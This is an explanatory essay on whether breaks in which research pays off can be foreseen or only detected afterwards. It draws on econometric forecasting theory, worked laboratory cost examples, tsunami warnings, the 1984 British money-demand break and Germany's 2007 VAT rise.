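# Can shifts in what research pays off be foreseen, or only detected afterward?

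## What would it mean to foresee a shift in research payoffs?

Research payoff is the amount of useful results a line of research produces per unit of effort or computing. Laboratories, funding agencies and individual researchers have to estimate it because they choose projects before they know the outcomes, and they mostly rely on what similar work produced in the past. This works until a new kind of hardware, a new law or an unexpected experimental result changes which research is productive. People whose judgment rests on the earlier period then keep recommending the wrong projects. Economists who forecast growth and inflation have studied the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

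The closest term economists have for research payoff is research productivity. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) start from models in which long-run growth is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher's work on that problem returns less than an eighteenth of what it did then. A forecaster can follow a decline spread over decades by extending the trend. It is harder to foresee a break, which is a lasting change in the relation the forecaster relies on. In research, that usually means a change in which kinds of work are productive.

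### Two methods and a fall in the price of computing

A hypothetical laboratory spends $12 million each quarter and can use either of two methods. A useful result from method A costs $75,000 in staff time and $25,000 in computing. A useful result from method B costs $25,000 in staff time and $125,000 in computing. The quarterly budget therefore buys 120 results with method A or 80 with method B.

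A research judge, a person or AI system that predicts which research ideas or directions will pay off, advises the laboratory. The judge has learned from twelve quarters of records in which A came out ahead by an average of 40 results, and it correctly recommends A. Then a new generation of chips cuts the price of computing by 80%.

| Price of computing | Cost of a result by A (dollars) | Cost of a result by B (dollars) | Results per quarter by A | Results per quarter by B |
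|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 100,000 | 150,000 | 120 | 80 |
| One fifth of old price | 80,000 | 50,000 | 150 | 240 |

If the laboratory stays with A, it now produces 90 fewer results each quarter than it would with B. Its own accounts show output rising from 120 to 150, so only somebody who still runs B can see the difference.

Econometricians call this kind of break a location shift. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, define it as a change in the equilibrium mean, the average level around which a quantity moves. They identify such shifts, when the model leaves them out, as the worst source of systematic forecast failure. Here the quantity is B's lead over A, and its average has moved from minus 40 to plus 90. Changes that leave the average alone do less damage. If the quarterly results had only become more erratic, with A still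 40 ahead on average, the judge would have missed more often, but A would still have been the right advice.

How long the wrong advice lasts depends partly on how far back the judge looks. Suppose other laboratories still run B and publish their results, so the judge receives figures for both methods at the end of each quarter. Suppose also that moving staff and machines from A to B takes another quarter, while the laboratory continues with A. A judge that averages B's lead over its entire record needs six new quarters to outweigh the twelve old ones. Including the quarter for moving, the laboratory loses 630 results over seven quarters. A judge that looks only at the latest four quarters changes its advice after two, so the laboratory loses 270 results over three quarters. However, one unusual quarter can more easily mislead this judge.

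Forecasting models in economics show the slow version of this. Many are built on the assumption that the economy returns to a long-run average, so they keep predicting a return to the old average after it has moved. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry plot successive forecasts of US output around the Great Recession of the late 2000s. The forecasts repeatedly predicted a rise while output was falling, and the errors persisted almost until the trough.

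Someone who reacts as fast as possible, recognising the reversal on the day the price falls, still loses 90 results while the laboratory moves. The judge with the four-quarter memory loses 270. A warning one quarter before the price falls lets the laboratory finish the move in time and lose none. At B's new price, 90 results cost 4.5 million dollars, more than a third of a quarter's budget.

### Foreseeing, detecting and explaining

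Foreseeing a break means raising its estimated probability before it begins, while detecting one means recognising it from data produced after it has begun. Someone who works out the reversal on the day of the price cut has detected it, though very early. They would have foreseen it if they had read about the chips a quarter before the chips went on sale and done the same calculation then.

If p is the price of computing as a fraction of the old price, a result costs 75 + 25p thousand dollars by A and 25 + 125p thousand dollars by B. The two costs are equal when p is one half, and B is cheaper below that. The judge could not have worked out this threshold from its record of wins, because the price had not moved in any of the twelve quarters. It needed information about how the costs divide and what the chip makers were planning.

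Real methods also change in value with the amount of computing used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The Transformer led throughout, but the payoff from choosing it grew with the budget.

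*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversal between two kinds of language model. Autoregressive models predict text from left to right, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, while the diffusion models in this study fill in masked tokens in any order. In earlier comparisons, each model saw its training text only once, and diffusion models needed up to 16 times more computing to reach the same quality. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 200 models on small fixed collections of text, with many passes over each. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models performed best after 50 passes and the diffusion models after 500. Autoregressive models were better when computing was limited, but diffusion models overtook them as it increased. The amount of computing at which this happened followed a formula whose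 only input is the amount of distinct text.

That formula is the counterpart of p = ½ in the example. The researchers fitted it to runs in which they had already trained both kinds of model on budgets large enough for the order to reverse, so they detected the reversal before they had a formula to foresee it. Somebody with a new collection of text can now use the formula to foresee where the order will change. But a judge that knew only the single-pass comparisons had no such formula and had good reason to prefer the autoregressive models.

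Foreseeing a shift and detecting one also have different limits. Castle and Hendry note that after a forecast has gone wrong, a forecaster can often correct the next ones from only a few observations, or switch to cruder methods that adapt quickly but have wider error ranges. No known method protects a forecast against a shift that happens after the forecast is made. Castle and colleagues therefore treat forecasting a break, for which they list six necessary conditions, separately from forecasting its course once it is under way.

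Explaining a break in hindsight is far easier than either. Once B has won, the cheaper chips look like an obvious sign, and people forget the other times chips got cheaper and no ranking changed. Fixing a forecast origin, the moment at which someone makes the forecast, and excluding all later information guards against this. In Castle and colleagues' account of the 2007–2010 financial crisis, some causes, such as subprime lending and high leverage, preceded the crisis and may have been visible, but the scale of banks' off-balance-sheet lending came to light only later. An explanation of the crisis can use all of these facts, but a claim that someone could have foreseen it can use only those known at the forecast origin.

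### Partly right forecasts

A forecast can be right about one aspect of a break and wrong about the rest. Castle and colleagues name four aspects, "occurrences, timings, signs and magnitudes", meaning whether a break will come, when, in which direction and how large it will be. They expect very wide margins of error on all four in economics.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the price of computing is about to change, because the news reports both a new chip factory, which could lower it, and a trade dispute, which could raise it. If the dispute has the larger effect and the price doubles, a result costs 125,000 dollars by A and 275,000 by B, and the old advice to use A is even stronger than before. Knowing that a shift will come, but not its direction, gives the laboratory no reason to prefer B.

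The size of the price fall matters just as much, because B becomes cheaper than A only if the price falls by more than half. If it falls by 40%, a result costs 90,000 dollars by A and 100,000 by B. A forecaster who said that computing would get cheaper and that this would help B would be right, but a laboratory that switched to B on this advice would still have made a mistake. A forecast could also be right about everything except the date. If the laboratory moves to B and the chips arrive a year late, it gets 80 results a quarter instead of 120 for four quarters. The 160 results it loses equal nearly two quarters of the later gain.

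For most of the history of computers, it has been fairly safe to predict that computing will get cheaper and that methods that use a lot of it will benefit, but that prediction isn't enough to decide when to switch to those methods.

### Payoff and popularity

Papers are easier to count than payoffs, but the number of papers can be a misleading measure of payoff. In the example, researchers might keep publishing papers that use A for years after the price cut, simply because most of them know how to use it. Many might also have started using B before it had a payoff.

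Research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training, shows how much a large literature can overstate the gains from a line of work. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, with equal care. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting one setting in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW twice as fast. A research judge that learned from the published tables would therefore have learned inflated figures. The ranking of optimizers also changed with the amount of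 training data. An optimizer called Muon led when data were modest for the size of the model, but two others overtook it when data were plentiful.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found something similar during a surge of papers on reinforcement learning, which here means training models by rewarding correct answers. One popular test was a 30-question mathematics competition, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. Rerunning the same model with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across the tests used. The gains reported for several methods on a small model were within that variation. These were small open models, so the result is weak evidence about how much reinforcement learning improved the largest ones. It does suggest that a research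 direction can yield large gains for the first few projects and very little for the many that follow, a difference that a count of papers would not show.

Attention to a topic can also change at a different pace from its payoff. *Paper Espresso* (2026), an analysis of AI papers, found that the median topic takes eight months to reach its peak and then loses half its prominence within a month. Measures of attention can also disagree with each other. Large language models were the most common topic but were far from drawing the most upvotes per paper.

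Citations are a better measure than either, since researchers tend to cite what they use. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a research judge from 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date and labelled by which paper had more citations. But a citation counts the same whether the paper took a year of computing or an afternoon, and the resources needed to get a result are what changed in the example.

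### Judges that learn from past outcomes

This matters more as AI systems begin to choose research as well as carry it out. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares the research choices of AI systems and human communities, points out that the taste of AI scientists increasingly shapes which research comes next. AI systems can learn such taste from past results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 6,000 pairs of earlier ideas, each labelled by which idea had won on more benchmarks. With a search tool for older papers, the model then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair contained at least one idea published after a cut-off date that served as the forecast origin. Past outcomes evidently hold information about new ideas. But a judge can be right on average over many pairs and still be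 wrong about the few comparisons that a break has reversed. The judge in the example had an excellent record on the day before the chips arrived. If many laboratories follow the same AI judge, they will also make the same mistakes. If they all drop B on its advice, nobody will produce the results that would show B had overtaken A.

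## What must be true before a break can be forecast?

The laboratory's judge had twelve quarters of results and no information about chips, so it could not foresee the reversal. News about chip makers would have removed only one of the obstacles. Castle and colleagues give six necessary conditions for successfully forecasting a break, and a forecaster who fails to meet even one can get the break right only by luck.

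| Condition | What it means for a research judge |
|---|---|
| The break is predictable | Something that happens earlier causes the change in which research pays |
| Relevant information exists | Somebody can observe or measure that cause |
| The forecaster has the information at the forecast origin | The judge learns of the cause before payoffs change, and not from a later history of the field |
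| The forecasting model includes the information | The judge can work out what the cause does to the payoff of particular methods |
| There is a workable way to choose the model | The judge can pick the right account of that effect over rival accounts before the break |
| The forecasts are accurate enough to use, and so are their margins of error | The laboratory can act on the forecast, and events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time |

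### Two tsunamis

Castle and colleagues illustrate the conditions with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, because people argue less about its causes than about those of an economic crisis. An undersea earthquake off the west coast of Sumatra set off the tsunami. The earthquake came from a release of tension in a subduction zone, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another. Geologists know that an earthquake lowers the stress in one part of a fault and raises it in others, which makes earthquakes predictable in principle, though with a wide margin of error on the date.

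Nobody had enough information to predict this earthquake. Researchers later showed that the stress in the region had been measurable, but nobody had measured it by December 2004, so forecasters could not have used it.

Forecasting when the waves would reach distant coasts was much easier. Forecasters could have warned the countries in the waves' path if the Indian Ocean had had sensors that detect a tsunami in the open sea, as the Pacific already did. They already knew from physical theory which model to use, and a model that includes a tsunami's starting point, speed and force gives the time and place of impact. The remaining error is small and comes from details of the seabed and shore.

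The Pacific tsunami warning system had a large test on 29 July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. According to *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, by McCreery, the director of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, the center put Hawaii on watch nine minutes after the earthquake and raised this to a warning at one hour and 18 minutes, once a deep-ocean sensor had confirmed a major tsunami. The first waves reached Hawaii about five hours and 52 minutes after the earthquake (The Watchers, 2025), or about four and a half hours after the warning. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, found that its model of the spreading waves agreed well with sensors farther from the source.

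The forecasters in 2025 detected the earthquake and then foresaw the arrival of the waves. A research judge may likewise be able to detect one event and foresee another. In the laboratory example, engineers design a chip, a factory makes it, the price of computing falls and method B overtakes method A. A judge that did not foresee the design could still foresee the reversal once the design became public. The laboratory needs a quarter to move to B, so the usefulness of the forecast depends on the lead time, the interval between the sign and the break.

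Research is harder to model than tsunamis because the judge has no equivalent of wave physics for most methods. The cost calculation in the laboratory example comes close, as does the formula Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted for diffusion models, but each covers only one comparison. Castle and colleagues say that building the relevant information into a model is always a problem in economics too.

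Forecasts about people can also change what people do. If a trusted forecaster warns of a crisis and governments prevent it, the forecast will look wrong. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has the brakes repaired, soon afterwards avoids a crash, and doesn't complain to the garage that the crash never happened. In research, a forecast could easily have the opposite effect and make itself come true. If many laboratories believe that B is about to pay off, they will assign people to work on it, and those people may improve B enough that it does.

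### Ordinary information and break drivers

Castle and colleagues divide the information a forecaster might use into two sets. The first, J, is ordinary information, the variables that explain outcomes while the relation between them holds. The second, K, contains break drivers, outside information that explains why the relation changes. In their example of British demand for money, incomes, prices and interest rates belong to J, and a new banking law belongs to K. For someone judging research proposals, J might include the proposal's quality, the team's record and its computing budget. K might include a new chip, a law on data use or an unexpected experimental result.

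Castle and colleagues acknowledge that the border between the two sets isn't sharp. The price of computing is an ordinary cost in the laboratory's accounts, but the engineering that suddenly lowers it happens elsewhere. Similarly, the banking law in their example affected the demand for money by changing an interest rate.

Their main equation adds the effects of the two sets. If T is the forecast origin, then

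expected outcome at T+1 = h0(J at T) + h1(K at T+1)

Here h0 is a fixed rule that turns ordinary information into a forecast. The second term, h1, is the amount by which break drivers move the outcome. It is zero in normal times and jumps to a new value when a shift happens.

In the laboratory, the outcome is B's lead over A in results per quarter. At the old price of computing, h0 is −40 on average and h1 is zero. When the price falls by 80%, h1 becomes 130 and the expected lead is 90. If the price fell by only 40%, h1 would be about 27, too small to change the advice.

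The second term was zero in all twelve of the judge's quarters, so more quarters at the old price would have improved its estimate of the first term but not of the second.

Another problem is that the equation uses the values of the break drivers at T+1, when the outcome arrives, but the forecaster has only earlier information. At best, the forecaster can replace h1 with its expected value given that information. If the information has no bearing on the shift, this expected value is zero, and the forecast is the same as one made from J alone. Castle and colleagues call finding better information "a daunting, but not impossible task". They suggest surveys, search-engine statistics and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but suspect that the bettors also tend to assume that no shift is coming.

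### "Breaks out" need "breaks in"

Castle and colleagues borrow the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's principle that "breaks out" need "breaks in". If B's lead jumped because the price of computing jumped, the price must have jumped first or at the same time. To foresee the change in the lead from the price, a forecaster can either forecast the price jump or wait for it and rely on a delay before the lead responds.

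The cause of a break can be as hard to forecast as the break itself. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon give the example of oil prices, which help to explain inflation but are at least as difficult to forecast. An economist can therefore know what caused the last jump in inflation and have no better idea of when the next one will come.

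Relying on a delay is more promising. If a chip maker publishes prices for chips it will ship next quarter, the judge can see the break in the price before any break in the results. The judge has no such interval if the maker cuts its prices without notice. Threshold models, which economists use for shifts that begin when a variable passes a limit, are a partial exception to the principle, because the variable can drift past the limit without jumping.

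Hendry and Mizon also draw some encouragement from the principle, since if a break in one place comes from a break in another, at least some shifts must be logically possible to foresee. But they allow for a third set of information, M, which is relevant but unknown to investigators. Forecasters can correct for a break caused by something in M only after it has happened, and nobody can establish in advance which breaks these will be. Predictability also depends on the observer. In one of Castle and colleagues' examples, somebody watching from the Moon could have foreseen Captain Cook's arrival in New Zealand, but the Maori on the shore could not.

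### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon distinguish three reasons why a forecast can fail. An outcome is intrinsically unpredictable if the available information does not change its odds, as with a fair die. With instance unpredictability, the forecaster knows the odds, including a small chance of an extreme outcome, but nobody can tell when that outcome will come or how large it will be. With extrinsic unpredictability, the odds shift without warning, so the probabilities the forecaster worked out beforehand are wrong.

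All three kinds of unpredictability occur in research. When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the same model with different random seeds, the differences in its scores were intrinsically unpredictable. Instance unpredictability is the problem for a funding agency that may know from long experience that one project in 200 returns fifty times as much as the rest, but not which one. The chips that put B ahead of A are an example of extrinsic unpredictability, because they changed the odds for every later project.

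The judge can't tell from a single surprising result whether B was lucky or has become better, but can tell from further results. A general inequality that Hendry and Mizon use puts the probability of an outcome ten standard deviations from the average at no more than one in 100, whatever the distribution. Two such outcomes in a row, if they are independent, have a probability of at most one in 10,000. A run of extreme results therefore suggests that the average has moved. If several laboratories that don't share equipment or staff all get remarkable results from B, the judge has good reason to think that B's payoff has changed, but will have detected the change only after it happened.

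The same event can fall into two of these categories, depending on whether the forecaster measures a rate of change or a level. Hendry and Mizon point out that one extreme value in a rate of change permanently shifts the level unless something soon reverses it. A discovery might be a single extreme year in a field's rate of improvement, but everyone who works in the field afterwards starts from a higher level, where methods that used to be worthless may be useful.

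### Why missing break drivers does more damage

Hendry and Mizon also explain why forecasters who lack information about shifts can repeatedly make large errors in the same direction. This seems to contradict a standard result in forecasting theory, that a forecaster with less information makes larger errors but is still right on average.

Suppose B's lead before the new chips averages minus 40, but also depends on which problems the laboratory works on. In half of the quarters the problems suit B, and its lead is 6 results higher than average. In the other half they suit A, and B's lead is 6 lower. Causes unrelated to the problems add random variation with a standard deviation of 8.

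A judge that knows which problems are coming has forecast errors with a standard deviation of 8. A judge without this knowledge forecasts minus 40 every time, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 64 plus 36). Neither judge is wrong on average, because the ups and downs the second judge misses cancel out. The second judge's past errors are also a fair guide to its future ones.

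Then the chips arrive and the average lead moves to plus 90. Both judges now forecast about 130 too low every quarter until they change their estimate of the average. Knowing about the problems barely helps the first judge.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) derives the general result that even a researcher who knows the exact process that generated the past data will make biased forecasts if the average of the outcome shifts. If everything else in the process changes but that average stays the same, the errors get larger but have no consistent direction.

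The paradox is resolved because the standard result averages over the odds at the time of the forecast, while the outcome depends on the odds in the next period. As long as the two sets of odds are the same, the missing information only makes the forecast less accurate.

Leaving out ordinary information is harmless in this sense only while the average of that information is stable. If the laboratory switched permanently to problems that suit B, the average lead would rise from minus 40 to minus 34. The judge that ignores the problems would then forecast 6 too low every quarter, so for that judge the choice of problems would have changed from ordinary information into a break driver.

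### A simulated break at period 95

A simulation by Castle and colleagues, in the same work that sets out the six conditions, gives good reason to doubt that a judge could protect itself by keeping records of everything that could one day matter. They generated 1,000 artificial histories of two variables, y and z. In each period, y equals 0.8 times its previous value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster can see z the whole time, and it fluctuates around an average of 4. It has no effect on y until period 95, when its previous value starts being added to y in full.

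The average of y is zero before the break. It rises to 4 in period 95, 7.2 in period 96 and 9.76 in period 97, toward a new long-run level of 20. The first step equals four standard deviations of the random error, and a standard statistical test can clearly detect it from the data for period 95. But every feasible forecasting method misses that period by 4 on average. A benchmark avoids this error only because the researchers gave it the date of the break and the new effect of z, which no real forecaster would have.

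| Method | Average error, period 95 | Period 96 | Period 97 | Period 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forecast that the latest value will repeat | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| Add the latest error to the old model's forecast | 4 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Benchmark with advance knowledge of the break | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Including z in the model makes little difference. The forecaster estimates the effect of z from data that include 94 periods in which z had no effect, so the estimate stays close to zero even after the true effect has become 1. To get a good estimate, the forecaster has to throw away the data from before the break, which requires knowing that there was a break.

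Watching z for unusual movements wouldn't have worked either, because the break was in z's effect on y, and z itself never jumped. A laboratory could be in the same position if it owned a large archive of old measurements that neither A nor B could use, and somebody then found a way to use it with B. The judge could have known the archive's size for years, and that size wouldn't have changed. Based on every past project, the archive would have seemed irrelevant. To forecast the break, the judge would have needed to foresee the discovery of how to use it.

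Adding the latest error to the next forecast works very well here from period 96, even without understanding the cause. But this correction also carries one period's random error into the next forecast. When Castle and colleagues made the first step smaller than a typical random error, using the correction gave worse forecasts than keeping the old model unchanged.

More recent work has made this kind of correction faster. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, use one or two large errors to work out whether a trend has changed and what the new trend is. They applied the method to British inflation, which rose from mid-2021 to more than 9% in late 2022. One set of forecasts tracked inflation for 16 months, past its peak and into the slowdown. They made these forecasts after the events, using only the data available when each forecast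 begins. The method still needs at least one large error before it can start, and they describe the shocks behind the rise as essentially unpredictable.

### What an imperfect sign is worth

In the simulation, a forecaster knew either everything about the break or nothing. Real forecasters will usually have partial information about a coming break, and it is possible to calculate how much that information improves a forecast.

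Suppose a payoff has a 0.3 probability of rising by 4 in the next period and otherwise stays the same. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, which counts large misses heavily. Ordinary random variation adds the same amount to this error however the forecaster treats the possible rise, so the calculation can leave that variation out. The example is easiest to follow with 100 such occasions, where the payoff rises on 30 of them.

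A forecaster who ignores the risk forecasts no change. The forecast is wrong by 4 on 30 occasions and right on the other 70. The squared errors add up to 30 × 16 = 480, which is 4.8 per occasion.

A forecaster who knows only the probability can do better by forecasting the average change, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. This is too low by 2.8 on 30 of 100 occasions and too high by 1.2 on the other 70. The squared errors total 30 × 7.84 + 70 × 1.44 = 336, or 3.36 per occasion. The forecast of 1.2 never comes true, because the payoff rises by either 4 or nothing, but no other single number gives a smaller mean squared error. Castle and Hendry note that the average is the best forecast in this sense only if the odds stay the same. If the probability were no longer 0.3, a different forecast would be best.

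Now suppose a sign comes before 80% of the rises and also appears on 20% of the occasions when no rise follows. The forecaster sees it 24 times before a rise and 14 times as a false alarm. On the 62 occasions without the sign, 6 rises still occur.

| | Occasions | Rises | Best forecast | Squared errors when the payoff rises | Squared errors when it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 38 | 24 | 4 × 24/38 = 2.53 | 24 × 1.47² = 52.1 | 14 × 2.53² = 89.4 | 141.5 |
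| No sign | 62 | 6 | 4 × 6/62 = 0.39 | 6 × 3.61² = 78.3 | 56 × 0.39² = 8.4 | 86.7 |

The two totals add up to 228.2, or about 2.28 per occasion. Using the sign has reduced the error by almost a third compared with forecasting 1.2 every time. In the equation, the forecaster has replaced the unknown h1 with an expected value of 2.53 when the sign appears and 0.39 when it doesn't.

The improvement depends on how cautiously the forecaster uses the sign. Someone who forecasts a rise of 4 whenever the sign appears, and no change otherwise, is wrong by 4 on 14 false alarms and 6 missed rises. The squared errors total 20 × 16 = 320, or 3.2 per occasion, hardly better than the 3.36 possible without the sign.

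How much a sign helps also depends on the base rate, the share of occasions on which a rise occurs. If that share were only 3%, there would be 30 rises in 1,000 occasions. The same sign would come before 24 of them and give 194 false alarms, so only 11% of its alarms would be right, compared with 63% at the earlier base rate. Making the best use of the sign would lower the mean squared error from about 0.47 to 0.44, a reduction of 6%.

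The forecaster in this example knows the base rate and both rates for the sign. A research judge would have to estimate all three from earlier breaks and from times when the sign appeared and nothing changed. For a kind of break that has happened only once or twice, the judge has almost no data to use.

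## Have economists ever forecast a break?

Castle and colleagues admitted in 2011 that they had no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting a break in economics. Leading indicators, which economists watch for early signs of change, had a poor record. Forecasters got no warning of the 2007–2010 financial crisis from any of its possible precursors. Castle and colleagues still thought it worth trying to forecast breaks, partly because forecasts of volcanic eruptions were once little better than fortune-telling and improved greatly over fifty years of research and data collection. Even the 2026 method for tracking British inflation starts only after a break.

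Forecasters should have a better chance of predicting breaks caused by new laws and taxes than those caused by financial crises or inflation shocks, because governments set dates for laws and taxes. Economists have closely studied two such changes, one in British banking in 1984 and one in German sales tax in 2007.

### British bank accounts in 1984

Keeping money in an account that pays no interest costs the owner the interest it could earn elsewhere. If other investments pay 10%, keeping £1,000 in the account costs £100 a year. If the bank begins to pay 7% on the account, the cost falls to £30, and the owner has good reason to keep more money there.

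Economists who modelled British demand for money wanted to explain M1, which consists of cash and sight deposits (bank deposits that customers can withdraw at once). Their model used spending, prices and the interest rate on three-month loans to local authorities. They used that rate to measure the interest people gave up by holding money, which was reasonable as long as most sight deposits paid no interest.

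Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, date the break in this relation to the third quarter of 1984. They attribute it to a Banking Act of that year, which they say legalised interest on sight deposits. This conflicts with a table in Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, which puts interest-bearing sight deposits at £4.3 billion at the end of 1979, about a seventh of M1. The table covers companies as well as households, so many ordinary customers may still have earned nothing. The *Finance Act 1984* did affect bank interest, by making banks pay income tax on the interest they gave depositors. The break may therefore have come from the spread of interest-bearing accounts together with this tax change, and may have had no single starting date.

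Some of this was public beforehand. According to Hansard (1984), the government told Parliament on 13 March 1984 that interest-bearing sight deposits were growing rapidly, that M1 was becoming a poor measure of money held for spending, and that this would probably continue. This was more than three months before the quarter in which Castle and colleagues place the break. The tax change was also announced in advance. The Spectator (1985) reported that the Chancellor had given the banks a year's notice, and Hansard records a minister confirming in December 1984 that the new scheme would start on 6 April 1985.

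A careful reader of these announcements could have foreseen that people would hold more M1 than the old model implied. The announcements did not indicate how much more, or how soon, and they left out a motive that Castle and colleagues describe. Some people had never declared the interest on their savings, and banks would now report it. If these people moved their savings into current accounts, they could start declaring interest without raising questions about earlier years, because those accounts had previously paid none.

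The old model failed badly. Like the models that kept forecasting a recovery in US output, it corrected its forecasts toward the old long-run relation, in this case by about a tenth of any excess each quarter. After the break, people held more money because it now earned interest. The model counted this extra money as an excess, so its forecasts were repeatedly too low.

Adding new data made the model follow events more closely but distorted its estimate of how fast people adjust their holdings. When Castle and colleagues estimated the model on the whole period, the correction fell from a tenth of the excess per quarter to a twentieth. People were probably returning to their preferred holdings about as fast as before, but the preferred level had moved, and the model could fit the new data only by weakening the correction.

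### A borrowed learning curve

The repair was to subtract the interest on sight deposits from the interest that people gave up. But people needed time to find out about the new accounts, so the model multiplies the interest on sight deposits by a weight that starts near zero and rises to one. In the nth quarter of the change, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(α − βn))

This is an S-shaped learning curve. Together, α and β determine when half of the adjustment is complete, and β alone determines how steeply the curve rises.

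Baba, Hendry and Starr (1992), in *The Demand for M1 in the U.S.A., 1960-1988*, used learning curves for new kinds of account in the United States. Hendry and Ericsson (1990), in *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money*, developed equations for Britain and the United States and took the British learning curve from the American work. Castle and colleagues later fitted the curve to British data and got 3.16 for α and 0.74 for β, compared with American values of 5.0 and 1.2. The two pairs of values give similar weights, although they look quite different.

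| Quarter | Weight with British values | Weight with American values |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, third | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1984, fourth | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 1985, first | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1985, second | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1985, third | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 1985, fourth | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 1986, first | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1986, second | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.12. Someone with the American values in summer 1984 could have forecast the pace of the British adjustment quite well.

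Such a forecaster would have had an advantage, because the first few British quarters contained too little information to estimate the curve. Castle and colleagues could first estimate it with data up to the first quarter of 1985, which gave 85.8 for α and 28.9 for β. These values imply that practically nobody had heard of the new accounts after two quarters, but that 71% of the adjustment was complete after three and all of it after four. They rejected this estimate and kept the weight at zero for the first three quarters. From the second quarter of 1985 the estimates were sensible, and using the curve cut the typical error of forecasts for the next eight quarters by 55%.

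For about the first three quarters, however, the simpler method of adding recent errors to the old model's forecast did better than the learning curve. After that, the learning curve did better. Castle and colleagues simulated a similar gradual break and found that forecasts made with the correct start date and curve shape, but without the curve's numerical values, were no better than repeating the latest value, even four periods after the start.

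The 2011 paper cites the British case as an example of forecasting a repeated break. But nobody had the American values in 1984, and Baba and colleagues did not submit the first version of their paper until January 1988, when the British adjustment was almost complete. In later tests, Castle and colleagues estimated the curve using only the data available at each forecast origin, but they had chosen the curve knowing what had happened. The case is therefore good evidence that forecasters can track a break soon after it starts, but weaker evidence that they can foresee its course.

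The American model was also less reliable than it had seemed. Baba and colleagues started from three episodes in which models of American money demand failed. From 1974 to 1976, people held much less money than the models forecast. In 1982 and 1983 they held much more, and during 1985 and 1986 M1 grew by over 20% after inflation. After Baba and colleagues added inflation, the risk of holding long-term bonds and the learning curves, a single unchanging equation fitted the whole period from 1960 to 1988. When they removed the new variables, the failures came back.

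Hess, Jones and Porter (1998), in *The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1*, reproduced these results for the original years, but found that the model, which had explained three past breakdowns, broke down completely over longer periods. They partly blamed the learning adjustment, which seems to have made people's demand for money look less sensitive to interest rates than it was. They also argued that economists could have anticipated the failure by testing how much the results depended on the model's details.

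This doesn't invalidate the S-shaped curve for Britain, since Castle and colleagues fitted it to British data. But a forecaster who borrows a curve from another country also takes on any errors in estimating it. Castle and colleagues use British data only up to mid-1989, because Abbey National, a large savings and mortgage lender, then became a bank and its deposits suddenly counted as part of M1.

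### The German tax rise of 2007

In November 2005, Germany's new governing coalition announced that value added tax, a sales tax included in shop prices, would rise from 16% to 19% on 1 January 2007. Forecasters therefore knew the date and size of the increase more than a year ahead. An item that cost 100 euros before tax would go from 116 to 119 euros, an increase of 2.6%. The obvious forecast was that prices of the affected goods would rise by 2.6% on 1 January.

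That forecast was right about the size of the effect but wrong about its timing. In *Price and volume effects of VAT increase on 1 January 2007* (2008), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, tracked the prices of 40 goods and services. The bank estimates that the tax rise added about 2.6 percentage points to their increase between April 2006 and December 2007. About half of the effect on services came in January 2007, but only a tenth of the effect on goods did. Roughly one in 20 men's hairdressers raised prices by exactly the amount of the tax increase on the day it took effect, and a third did not change their prices in those 21 months. Tobacco companies had already raised their prices by an average of 5% in October 2006.

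Estimates vary on how much of the effect came early. According to *Inflation Smoothing and the Modest Effect of VAT in Germany*, core inflation, which excludes the most volatile prices, rose by 0.36 percentage points before the tax rise and by another 0.40 points when it took effect, so nearly half of the estimated effect came early. For consumer prices as a whole, the Bundesbank estimates that just under 30% of the effect came in 2006, about a third at the start of 2007 and the rest later that year. Both estimates depend on how the researchers separate the tax from everything else that moves prices, but in both, a substantial part of the break came before its official date.

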